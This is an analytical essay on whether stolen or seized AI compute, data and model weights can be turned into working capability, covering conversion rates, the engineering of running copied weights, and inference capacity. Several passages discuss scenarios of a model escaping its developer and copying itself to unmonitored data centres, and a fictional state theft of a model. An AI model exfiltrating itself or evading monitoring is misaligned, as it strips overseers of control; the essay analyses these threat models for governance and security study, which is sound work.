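# Whether Control of Compute, Data or Model Weights Can Be Converted into Usable AI Capability

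## What converting a seized input into AI capability means

Developing one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The developer also needs a very large number of specialised chips, a great deal of data, and people who know how to use both. Governments and researchers have therefore worried that an actor might instead take what somebody else has built. It might steal a trained model, occupy the territory where a chip factory stands, order a domestic company to hand over its data centres, or break into them over a network.

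Conversion is whatever has to happen after an input is seized for it to provide usable AI capability. A captured data centre needs electricity to run, and a copied model can't be used until somebody loads it on to suitable chips. Whoever gains control of the asset (the "taker") still has to find out how much working capability it yields, how soon, and for how long before it goes out of date.

### Inputs, training and inference

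*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data is the raw material, mostly text, images and recordings. Algorithms include the source code that defines a model's structure and the method of training it. Compute is processing power, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. People are the remaining input, and chips and data do not replace them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most current systems. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but they contributed a new idea.

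Training turns these inputs into a model. Current models are neural networks, which are made up of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes less compute but a lot of human labour. Finally, they build software around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

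Inference means running the finished model to get output. A single run takes very little compute compared with training, but the total across many runs is large. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of the company's workload. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, have since increased the compute needed for each answer.

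Model weights are tempting to steal because they hold the result of nearly all the work that came before. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, write that weights embody the compute, processed data and algorithmic improvements that went into them, and that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The qualification matters because a thief who avoids the cost of training still has to pay for inference.

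In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Dafoe (2018) listed the plausible inputs to AI progress as compute, talent, data, insight and money. He called for models of what he termed the AI production function, which relates these inputs to the resulting performance. He asked how far performance scales with each input, how quickly an actor can buy these assets, and how easily a newcomer can enter or leapfrog, but he left these questions for others to answer. An actor that has seized one input also needs to know how quickly it can buy, build or seize the rest.

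Dafoe also wanted to predict the ratio of training costs to running costs, which largely determines what stolen weights are worth. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and its owner spends $300 million a year running it. A thief who runs it at the same scale saves a quarter of the first year's total cost. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the compute spent on inference grows a hundredfold. The thief then saves only the price of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, and faces running costs far above that price. The numbers in this thought experiment overstate the case, because developers have continued to train larger models, but the growth of reasoning systems does shift costs towards inference.

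### Copied assets and taken assets

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Chips are both rival and excludable. Sastry and colleagues stress that data, algorithms and trained models are non-rival and easy to share, which is their main reason for thinking that governments will find chips easier to control than anything else in AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes model weights as excludable only until they leak.

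Some assets are copied when they are seized, and others are carried off. A thief who copies a set of weights leaves the developer with a model that works as well as before, while an army that carries off a cluster of chips leaves the owner without them. Denying a rival an asset is therefore a different result from gaining the use of it. Suppose the asset produces a monthly output of V for its owner, and the taker can get a fraction r of that output from it. The taker gains rV in either case. If the asset was copied, the owner still has V, but if it was carried off, the owner loses V and the gap between them moves by (1 + r)V in the taker's favor. If r is zero, copying the asset changes neither side's output, but carrying it off still reduces the owner's by V. A state might thus have a military reason to seize or destroy a chip factory that it could never operate, but it would have little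 reason to copy a model that it could never run.

Export controls deny an input to others without giving the country that imposes them more of it to use. When the United States barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022, it did not acquire any computing power.

Copying and taking are not always distinct. A developer whose weights leak keeps its capability but may lose its market. A taker in physical control of a data centre could copy the weights and then erase the owner's, which turns a copy into a seizure. Algorithms are even harder to classify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such insights, unlike weights, are not contained in a single digital file but spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in one short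 conversation. An intruder can copy them without depriving anybody of them, but will have trouble knowing whether the copy is complete.

Sources disagree about how much a copy of the weights is worth. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), in a passage recommending hardware that protects weights, argues that a thief can replicate the model's capabilities without doing the research behind them, and that a rival state could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes almost all of the weights' value to their combination with the compute, data and expertise needed to use them. Both can be right, because a thief does not have to repeat the research but still needs chips and engineers. A state with large data centres of its own would come close to the outcome that *AI Security Priorities* describes, while a criminal group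 with a few rented servers would not, even with identical files.

### The takers and what they lack

A seized asset usually produces less than expected because it has been separated from its complementary inputs, the things it needs to produce (power, spare parts, software and staff). Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, made this point about ordinary factories. Much of the manufacturing in advanced economies relies on workers with firm-specific training, so a machine that a conqueror ships home may lose most of its usefulness without the people who ran and serviced it.

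Takers differ greatly in which of these inputs they already have. A thief, whether a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, typically gets a copy and no hardware. In one scenario in Wasil and colleagues, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The scenario moves directly from theft to use without specifying which chips the state runs the model on or how many it can spare. That is a fair simplification in a study of how the US government should prepare for emergencies, but it means the scenario is not evidence that conversion would be quick.

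An occupying state, by contrast, holds the buildings, the machines and perhaps the local power grid, but may lack the cooperation of the staff and of foreign suppliers. Skilled workers can flee, and the most skilled usually have the best access to international transport, though Brooks gives this little weight because a fast and ruthless conqueror can close the borders. Losing suppliers is a harder problem to solve because a few firms dominate several key steps in making AI chips, and most of them would be outside the occupied territory.

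Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalise AI development if AI systems began to speed up AI research dangerously. A government that took over companies under its own jurisdiction would find the chips, weights, power contracts and staff in one place and already working together, and it would have the law on its side. Anyone else seizing these inputs would start with a less complete set. The government could still lose researchers who would rather resign than work for the state, and with them their tacit knowledge, meaning skills they have never fully written down.

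The last kind of taker is an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Wasil and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which the developer's safety team fears that a model will break out of its secure environment and copy itself to a remote data centre. Such a system would not need to steal know-how, since by assumption it already outperforms the engineers. But it would have no chips or power of its own, could not do physical work itself, and would always run on somebody else's inference compute. The scenario seems to account for this, since the system has to work out robotics and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it depends on.

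### Conversion rate, delay and lead

A measure from the study of conquest can be applied to seized AI inputs with small changes. The political scientist Peter Liberman, who argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers could profit from industrial societies, used the term cumulativity for the degree to which captured resources add to the conqueror's own. Cumulativity is e divided by m, where e is the share of the captured economy that the conqueror extracts and m is the share of its own economy that it mobilises. If a state mobilises 30 per cent of its output at home and extracts 30 per cent from the occupied country, cumulativity is 100 per cent, and the captured economy counts in full. If it extracts only 15 per cent, cumulativity is 50 per cent, and the captured economy counts as if it were half its size.

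The conversion rate, r, for a single asset is the output a taker gets from it divided by the output its original owner got. Output is whatever the asset produces, such as computing work for a cluster, finished chips for a factory or completed tasks for a model. The owner had all the complementary inputs in place, so a shortfall below 1 mostly measures what the taker lacks. The rate can exceed 1 if the owner underused the asset, for example by leaving chips idle half the day. With model weights, a low rate can reflect smaller scale rather than lower quality. A thief with a tenth of the owner's inference compute, used equally well, has a conversion rate of about 0.1, even though each answer is as good as the owner's.

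Conversion also involves a delay, T, between gaining control of an asset and getting useful output from it. If a seized cluster yields nothing for six months and 40 per cent of its former output after that, r is 0.4 and T is six months. In the first year the taker gets 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months' worth of the cluster's old output, or 20 per cent of what the owner would have had. Over two years the taker gets 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 months' worth out of 24, or 30 per cent. In general the taker's share over a period of H months is r(1 − T/H), which in this example approaches 40 per cent as H grows. The owner loses all twelve months of output in the first year, including 9.6 months' worth that the taker doesn't gain.

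Assessing a seized model requires one more quantity, the lead (L), which is how many months the model is ahead of the best model the taker could otherwise use, such as one of its own or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. If a stolen model is ten months ahead and takes four months to put to work, the taker has something better than its alternatives for about six months, if those alternatives keep improving at the same pace. If the delay is longer than the lead, the taker might as well have waited. Lead depends on the taker as much as on the model. A state with an excellent AI industry would probably run stolen weights well and soon, but it already has good models, so its lead from the same theft is shorter than that of a group with only open-weight models.

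These quantities exclude the cost of seizing the asset. Brooks explains that Liberman similarly left out the cost of the fighting and any sanctions by outside states. The fighting can be left out here too, but sanctions must be included because a foreign supplier's refusal to send spare parts directly lowers the conversion rate. Brooks also objects that Liberman's cases include only conquests in which the occupier had enough control to attempt extraction, and that countries that are easy to conquer may also be easy to exploit. A conversion rate taken from past seizures would have the same bias, and would probably be too high for an asset whose owners and workers were determined to resist.

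| Asset | Copied or taken | What it needs | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copied | Chips for inference, software to run the model, engineers | The training cost that a thief avoids falls about fourfold a year at GPT-4 level |
| Data | Copied | Algorithms, chips for training, engineers | Older text keeps much of its use; facts about the present go stale |
| Chips | Taken | Power, cooling, networking, software, spare parts, operators | Computing per dollar doubles about every three to five years, on a 2017 estimate |
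| Chip factories | Taken | Trained staff, chip designs, materials, parts and servicing for the machines | The plant lasts for years; its products fall behind those of newer factories |

The fourfold figure for weights comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. At that rate, a thief who takes six months to get a GPT-4-level model running has by then lost half the saving on training. The figure for chips is an estimate by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Dafoe. It covers computing hardware in general and predates the current generations of AI chips, so it is a rough guide at best. The entries for data and factories are judgements about whether their value rises or falls over time, and are not based on measured rates.

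## From copied weights to a running model

The claim that a thief could use a model for a tiny fraction of its training cost comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report argues that someone who holds the weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. It estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and says a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. On this view, theft gives an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

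We can check this against companies that host open-weight models, which still have trouble even though they hold the weights lawfully, with documentation and often the developer's help. Besides RAND's two items, they need a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens a model takes as input, and inference code, which carries out the model's arithmetic. For many uses they also need an agent harness, the software that runs a model in a loop with tools and memory.

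### The contents of a weight file

A weight file is a list of numerical arrays, each with a name, a shape and a number format. An engineer can use these to tell how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and whether the model is a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. If the model belongs to a familiar family, these details describe most of its architecture.

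The shapes of the arrays don't fully determine how to run the model, though. Current models relate the words of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention, which runs in several parallel "heads". An array with 4,096 columns could serve 32 heads of 128 columns or 64 heads of 64. The file also omits the fixed functions that a network applies between multiplications by learned weights, because those functions are in the code. Google's open-weight Gemma models, for example, need an approximate version of a function called GELU, but some of the software first used to run them applied the exact version. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) explains that the exact version is wrong for those weights because training fitted them to the approximation.

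Gemma 2, the next generation, also needs soft-capping, a fixed function that limits how large certain intermediate values can grow. Unsloth, the software company that Han runs with his brother, reported that leaving out part of it made the 9-billion-parameter model's predictions only somewhat worse, but that the 27-billion-parameter model needed it. Meta's Llama 4 has more settings of this kind, which appear in Llama Stack's *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify*, a correction to published code for running the model. One setting controls how often a layer ignores word order, and another controls how large a chunk of text the attention mechanism handles at once. The correction added two settings for scaling word positions.

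The tokenizer is also separate from the weights. A weight file has one row of numbers for each token, which gives the size of the vocabulary but not the text each row stands for. Without the tokenizer, someone who takes the weights can't convert text into input for the model. A thief may well find the tokenizer, because it is a small file and the developer has to keep a copy wherever the model runs, but the file can contain errors. Willison reported in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with one fault in the tokenizer definition and another in the chat template.

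A chat template is the fixed layout in which a model expects to receive a conversation, with special markers that identify who is speaking. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, on its own layout, harmony, and states in its guide to the format that the models will not work correctly without it. A user's report, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists several places where the template supplied with the weights departs from OpenAI's specification, mostly in how the model calls tools.

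### Fitting the model into memory

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, is about as large a model as a thief is likely to find outside the leading American laboratories. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), it is a mixture of experts with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5 per cent, are active for any one token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes. But the selection changes from token to token, so a server has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters in its chips' memory to answer quickly.

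At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 TB, or 1,050 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. A server with eight of them has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB, which leaves 78 GB after the weights are loaded. Two such servers have 2,256 GB and leave 1,206 GB.

The remaining memory has to hold the model's intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. Mistral Large 4 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, and on a single server all users together would have to share 78 GB. One server can therefore run the model, but poorly. Doubling the hardware gives the taker about fifteen times as much working memory.

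A taker short of chips can save memory by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. The table gives the memory needed to store the weights of Mistral Large 4 in three number formats, ignoring the few per cent that the formats add.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Left on 8 chips of 141 GB | Left on 16 chips of 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | Does not fit | 156 GB |
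| 1 | 1,050 GB | 78 GB | 1,206 GB |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 603 GB | 1,731 GB |

This arithmetic is consistent with the instructions for an earlier model, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. vLLM's setup guide, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, recommends eight H200 chips for the one-byte version, with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. For the half-byte version, it recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and shorter inputs, ideally under 64,000 tokens.

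RAND's price for inference is also still accurate. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, about a fifth of a cent per thousand. That price depends on the host keeping its servers busy with many customers, whereas a thief with one user pays for a whole server however little it produces. Many companies and universities could still afford one or two servers. A taker's total stock of chips is a much harder constraint, because it limits how many copies the taker can run at once.

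### Moving a model to other chips

Whoever takes a model's weights may not own the kind of chip the developer used. Google trains its models on processors it designed, called TPUs, while most other organisations have graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD. The weights are numbers and can be copied to anything with enough memory, but the code is harder to move because engineers write the fast arithmetic routines for one family of chips at a time.

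Llama 4 Maverick lost almost no accuracy when moved from Nvidia chips to AMD's. The vLLM project, which develops a widely used open-source program for serving models, ran the model on its program and compared the results with the scores Meta had reported. On MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Meta reported 80.5 per cent. The model scored 80.4 on Nvidia's H100, 80.2 on the H200 and 80.4 on AMD's MI300X. On ChartQA, which tests the reading of charts, all three were 0.6 or 0.7 points below Meta's 90. Users of AMD chips had to build the program from its source code, a minor inconvenience.

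Chips that differ more from one another cause subtler faults. Several of the faults listed in Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) came from rounding. Google's code stored each word's position as a whole number, while Keras, a popular library, stored it in a 16-bit format too coarse for large values. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so the order of those two words was lost. A program with such a fault gives slightly worse answers on long texts but no error message, so the people running it will find the fault only if they suspect a problem and check for it.

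Sometimes the taker's chips lack a number format that the developer relied on. Nvidia's B200 supports the half-byte format of Mistral Large 3 directly and runs it much faster. On the older A100 and H100, according to vLLM's guide, the program uses another method that still saves memory but is only as fast as the one-byte version. The model still runs on these chips, but each answer costs more.

Groq and Cerebras, which make AI processors that are not GPUs, have both served large open-weight models soon after release. *Born To Be Agentic* reports that hosts, including Groq, quickly adopted Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These cases probably make the task look easier than it would be for most groups that take a model's weights. Chip makers employ compiler engineers, have a commercial reason to get popular models working, and work from public documentation.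 A group with unusual chips, immature software and a stolen model would have to do the same job alone. Stolen code might not run on its machines, but its engineers could still read the code to learn which functions and settings the model needs.

### What independent hosts achieve with the same weights

Software for running a new open-weight model often appears on the day of release. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, and vLLM supported it the same day, with work by engineers at Red Hat (2025). Correct output took longer. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) tried one of the models through a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and got the words "The reason" repeated until the response reached the output limit. On 7 April Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, acknowledged that quality was mixed across services and said he expected the public implementations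 to need several days to work properly (also reported by VentureBeat).

The faults were real, although Meta had a motive to blame the hosts because critics were accusing it of training on benchmark questions. Digits, an accounting software company, got about 46 per cent accuracy from Llama 4 Scout on its own test, and 51.9 per cent with the same weights after a round of corrections to vLLM. One correction stopped vLLM from sharing a normalisation step across attention heads that should have been normalised separately.

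The release of gpt-oss allows a better comparison, because the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the same test on many hosts' versions of the larger model. It ran questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a mathematics competition, 32 times on each version. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the results on 15 August, ten days after OpenAI published its first guides to the models. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 per cent. Groq had 86.7, Amazon 83.3 and Microsoft's Azure 80. A host that sold a heavily compressed version had 36.7.

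Azure's problem was a single setting, which lets users choose how long gpt-oss reasons before it answers. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting, so every request ran at medium effort. By 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3 per cent, while Amazon had 80 and Google's cloud service, which was new to the comparison, had 83.3. So several hosts got the model right within ten days, Azure and Groq did so within about two weeks, and Amazon and Google took longer. OpenAI had expected such delays, and its guide for hosts, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, warns that good performance "might take some time".

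The worst failures involve tools. A model acting as an agent has to request a search or other program in an exact format, and one misplaced character may make the request fail. On Moonshot AI's published test of 4,000 requests for Kimi K2, the company's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the public weights, run with vLLM, produced 218 on the same test, a conversion rate of 0.17 in the terms used for seized assets.

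The engineer found three faults, none of them in the weights. vLLM omitted the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text. It also converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template pasted the programming notation for that list into the conversation. vLLM's code for reading tool calls also discarded any call whose label differed slightly from the official pattern. After Moonshot's staff corrected the template files, the number of valid calls rose to 971 or 1,007 (the account gives both), a conversion rate between 0.75 and 0.79.

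Most of the remaining gap comes from software that Moonshot runs around the model. When run on vLLM, Kimi K2 would sometimes call a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service uses a component called the Enforcer to restrict the model's output to the tools in the current request. The service also relabels old tool calls before the model reads them. Neither feature is in the weight file, so a thief who copied only that file would have to notice they were missing and write substitutes.

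Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that these differences between the company's own service and those of other hosts were widespread. Moonshot had traced many of the early complaints to the wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token. It responded with six tests, which together take about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Checking an installation therefore takes very little time or hardware, provided that somebody has published the correct results.

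Wider surveys also find that hosts differ, though a difference does not always mean that the model has been degraded. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services with that of the weights Meta had released for four Llama models. Eleven of the services failed a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers came from the same distribution. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of input tokens that nine services reported with the number the auditors had sent. Five reported a surplus, a sign that the host was adding hidden instructions, and the statistical test rejected all five. A host can therefore fail the test by adding instructions, without changing the weights. *DiFR* (2025) similarly cautions that, in a small audit of hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a different tokenizer or chat template could produce the same signal as a degraded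 model.

Quantisation seems to make models noticeably worse at hard problems. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering the larger gpt-oss model and found that the six using a compressed 8-bit version scored on average 5.5 points lower than the other 13 on a set of mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on the AIME. The preprint gives the widest AIME gap as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Someone who takes a model's weights and compresses them to half the memory should still expect some loss of performance.

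Many companies can nevertheless host open-weight models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that routes requests between hosts, found that 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, among the most popular open-weight models in their sample. The hosts listed similar prices but differed considerably more in speed, maximum input length and error handling.

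A thief might do better or worse than these companies. Hosts compress models to save money, which a thief who cares more about quality than cost would not need to do. But hosts also get complaints from customers, answers from the developer's engineers, and corrected files to download, and a thief would get none of these. If the stolen model is on public sale, the thief could compare its output with that of the official service, but this would not be possible with an unreleased model.

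### Unfamiliar architectures and stolen code

RAND's researchers count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a large language model from Meta, spread online, and in January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral AI confirmed the leak of a model that approached GPT-4 in performance. The LLaMA leak shows that nobody can recall weights once they are public. It is weaker evidence that weights alone are enough to get a model running, because Meta had already published code to run the model and a paper on its architecture, so the people who downloaded the weights didn't have to reconstruct either.

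It would be harder to run an unreleased model with a secret architecture from a list of named arrays alone. Informal estimates of the work start at many person-months and extend, if the design contains enough novelties, to millions of person-years, most of it spent reinventing the missing algorithms. The high estimates reflect how many combinations of design choices are possible. If a model depends on 20 independent yes-or-no choices that cannot be determined from the file, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assemble it. A choice that nobody outside the developer has thought of would not be among the options the thief would try.

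The high end seems too pessimistic for any model that resembles its published predecessors. Engineers don't have to test a million combinations if they can tell when they have got one choice right. Errors in open-weight models often made the output worse without ruining it. The smaller Gemma 2 got only somewhat worse without part of its soft-capping, and Llama 4 Scout still produced sensible text with a faulty normalisation step. If getting each of 20 choices right improves the output by itself, they need about 20 comparisons. The high end becomes plausible if several unknown choices interact so that the output is noise until all of them are right.

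Graded errors also make it hard to know when to stop debugging. A thief whose copy of a secret model scores 46 per cent on a test cannot tell that it should score 52. For Gemma, the two brothers behind Unsloth found eight faults in about a week, but they had Google's technical report and reference code to compare against, and even the report seemed to contain a mistake in one of the conversation markers. Several person-months does not seem excessive for someone working on a new architecture without a report or reference code.

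But whoever steals the weights would probably take the code as well. RAND's own reasoning supports this. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an engineer could memorize a description of the architecture, and many more employees need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. A server that runs the model also has to hold working inference code and a tokenizer. An intruder who could copy terabytes of weights from that server could surely copy these too, since they add only a few megabytes.

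The reply fails in some cases. A thief might reach only a storage system or backup that holds the weights without the code. Or the code might depend on internal libraries and chips that the thief doesn't have, so the thief could use it only as documentation. A thief can check whether a copy of the inference code is complete by trying to run it, which isn't possible with the scattered algorithmic insights that developers also try to protect.

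RAND's conclusion looks right for the most likely theft, in which a competent group takes both the weights and the code and has one or two suitable servers. Judging by open-weight releases, such a group should have the model answering questions within days and performing close to its proper quality within weeks. It would take many months only if the architecture were unfamiliar and the group had neither the code nor help from an engineer who knows the design. But RAND's list of two prerequisites is too short, and what it omits matters more for some uses than for others. Someone seeking dangerous information from the model would barely notice the difference between Azure's 80 per cent and the 93 per cent of better hosts. For long tasks that use tools, however, the group could at first get less than a fifth as many working tool calls as the owner, as the engineer who tested Kimi K2 on vLLM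 did on the first attempt.

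## From a running model to useful work at scale

The amount of work a stolen model can do depends on how much inference compute the thief has. Even a model that answers questions correctly may not do enough work to justify the theft. Copying the weights does not provide any compute, so the need for it remains a second barrier after the weights have been obtained.

### How many agents a stock of chips can run

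An agent here means one instance of a model working through a task, with its own conversation and tools. A server keeps one set of weights in memory and shares it among many agents. The number of agents that can run at once depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do and how much each agent uses.

Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A model with P active parameters therefore needs 2P operations per token, and an agent that produces s tokens per second needs 2Ps operations per second. The chips have a combined peak speed of C operations per second, but on a real workload they achieve only a fraction u of it, their utilisation. Dividing what the chips deliver by what one agent needs gives the number of agents:

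N = C × u / (2 × P × s)

If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit arithmetic, then C is 10¹⁹. At a utilisation of 0.1, the chips deliver 10¹⁸ operations per second. Suppose the model has 49 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4, and each agent writes 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. Each agent then needs 2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 50 = 4.9 × 10¹² operations per second, so the chips can run about 204,000 agents.

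That is about 20 agents per chip, and the total falls in proportion as the taker has fewer chips.

| Chips | Agents at 50 tokens per second | Agents at 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 163 | 16 |
| 100 | 2,040 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 20,400 | 2,040 |
| 10,000 | 204,000 | 20,400 |

Longer reasoning reduces the number of tasks a server can finish, just as losing chips would. At 50 tokens per second, a task that uses 100,000 tokens occupies an agent for 33 minutes, and one server could finish about 7,000 such tasks a day. If the model reasons ten times as long, each task takes five and a half hours and the server finishes 700 a day. A taker who wants answers as quickly as before has to generate 500 tokens per second for each agent, and can then run only a tenth as many agents.

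Chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data, so a utilisation of 10 per cent is not necessarily wasteful. They have to read the active weights from memory for every token. Nvidia's H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second but read only about 4.8 × 10¹² bytes from memory in that time, or roughly 200 operations for every byte. If each weight takes up one byte, a single conversation needs only two operations per byte, so the chip works at about 1 per cent of its peak.

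Hosts raise utilisation by batching, which means advancing many conversations together so that each weight read from memory is used for several of them. Mixtures of experts make this harder because each conversation uses only some of the weights at each step. If each uses one weight in 20, and different conversations use different ones, a host needs about 200 simultaneous conversations before the average weight is used for ten of them and utilisation reaches 10 per cent. The chips also have to read each conversation's stored intermediate results, which no other conversation can share.

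Utilisation therefore depends on how the taker uses the chips as well as on the chips themselves. A thief with one user gets about a tenth of the efficiency assumed above. A taker who wants faster agents has to use smaller batches, which lowers u, so the right-hand column of the table is optimistic. A server may also run out of memory before it reaches its computing limit. On a single server with 78 GB free after loading Mistral Large 4, 163 agents would have less than half a gigabyte each for everything they had read and written.

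The biggest unknown is P, because the leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. If the model had 490 billion active parameters, the same 10,000 chips would run 20,400 agents.

### Aims that need few copies and aims that need many

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons an attacker might want a frontier model and a couple of reasons the theft might disappoint. Banerjee says the list was written hastily, and it isn't arranged by scale. But the number of copies of the model each aim requires largely determines who could achieve it after taking the weights.

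Selling or publishing the weights requires almost no inference. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for them, but doubts they are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would also need enough chips to run the model at scale, so the best customers would be states with many to spare. Ideologically motivated hackers might publish the weights. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do so, because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically.

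Another aim is misuse after removing the model's safeguards, and Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. Such uses need very different amounts of compute. A few people who want technical advice about a weapon need only one conversation at a time. A single cyber operation might occupy a few dozen agents, which one server can easily run. But a state that wanted to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would have to process 10¹² tokens a day. At a utilisation of 0.1, that takes about 11,000 chips, or perhaps a few thousand, since chips process existing text more efficiently than they write new text. The state would probably use a smaller model for most of this reading, which would leave it little reason to steal a large one.

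Running a model as a public service takes far more hardware than just getting it to run. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale, which come partly from batching. The state might compete if it had an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market, but Banerjee expects the developer would respond by releasing its best model. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that a new Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for tokens if it did nothing else, so meeting all of that demand would take one to two million such chips. This estimate is rough because it comes from a state newspaper's visit to a showcase facility.

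Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The argument is that if OpenAI had a model that made its own research five times faster, a thief could use it internally and get the same speedup. But OpenAI's speedup would also depend on the chips that ran thousands of copies of the model and tested their ideas, so a thief with a tenth of those chips would get a smaller speedup.

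The taker might also be the model itself, copying its weights to a cluster that nobody monitors. It could keep running with a handful of copies. To do much more than that, it would need about as many chips as any other taker with the same aim, and heavy use of somebody else's chips would be hard to hide.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast of AI development, describes a theft meant to speed up research. The American company OpenBrain uses its own models to improve the next ones. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese intelligence officers think they may get only one chance to steal a model. They could take Agent-1, which would raise China's research speed by nearly 50 per cent, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. They wait, and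 in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress.

In the scenario, DeepCent's engineers first have to get the stolen Agent-2 running efficiently on their own chips. DeepCent has the equivalent of two million H100 chips in one development zone, about half as much compute as OpenBrain. Its chips are of lower average quality and of several kinds, which makes them hard to connect, and many can't use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The scenario treats overcoming these problems as mostly a matter of effort and testing, at which Agent-2 itself excels. Within a month or so, DeepCent's utilisation is only slightly below that of the American companies. If both companies give the same share of their compute to the model, the conversion rate is about 0.5 and the delay is about a month.

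The conversion rate is reasonable, because it is the ratio of the two stocks of compute. The delay is more doubtful, because hosts of open-weight models have often needed days or weeks to get correct output, even on familiar chips and with the developer's help. Agent-2 could help install itself, since a model that runs slowly can still help engineers make it run faster. The scenario offers the least support for its claim that a mixture of older chips ends up being used nearly as efficiently as OpenBrain's chips.

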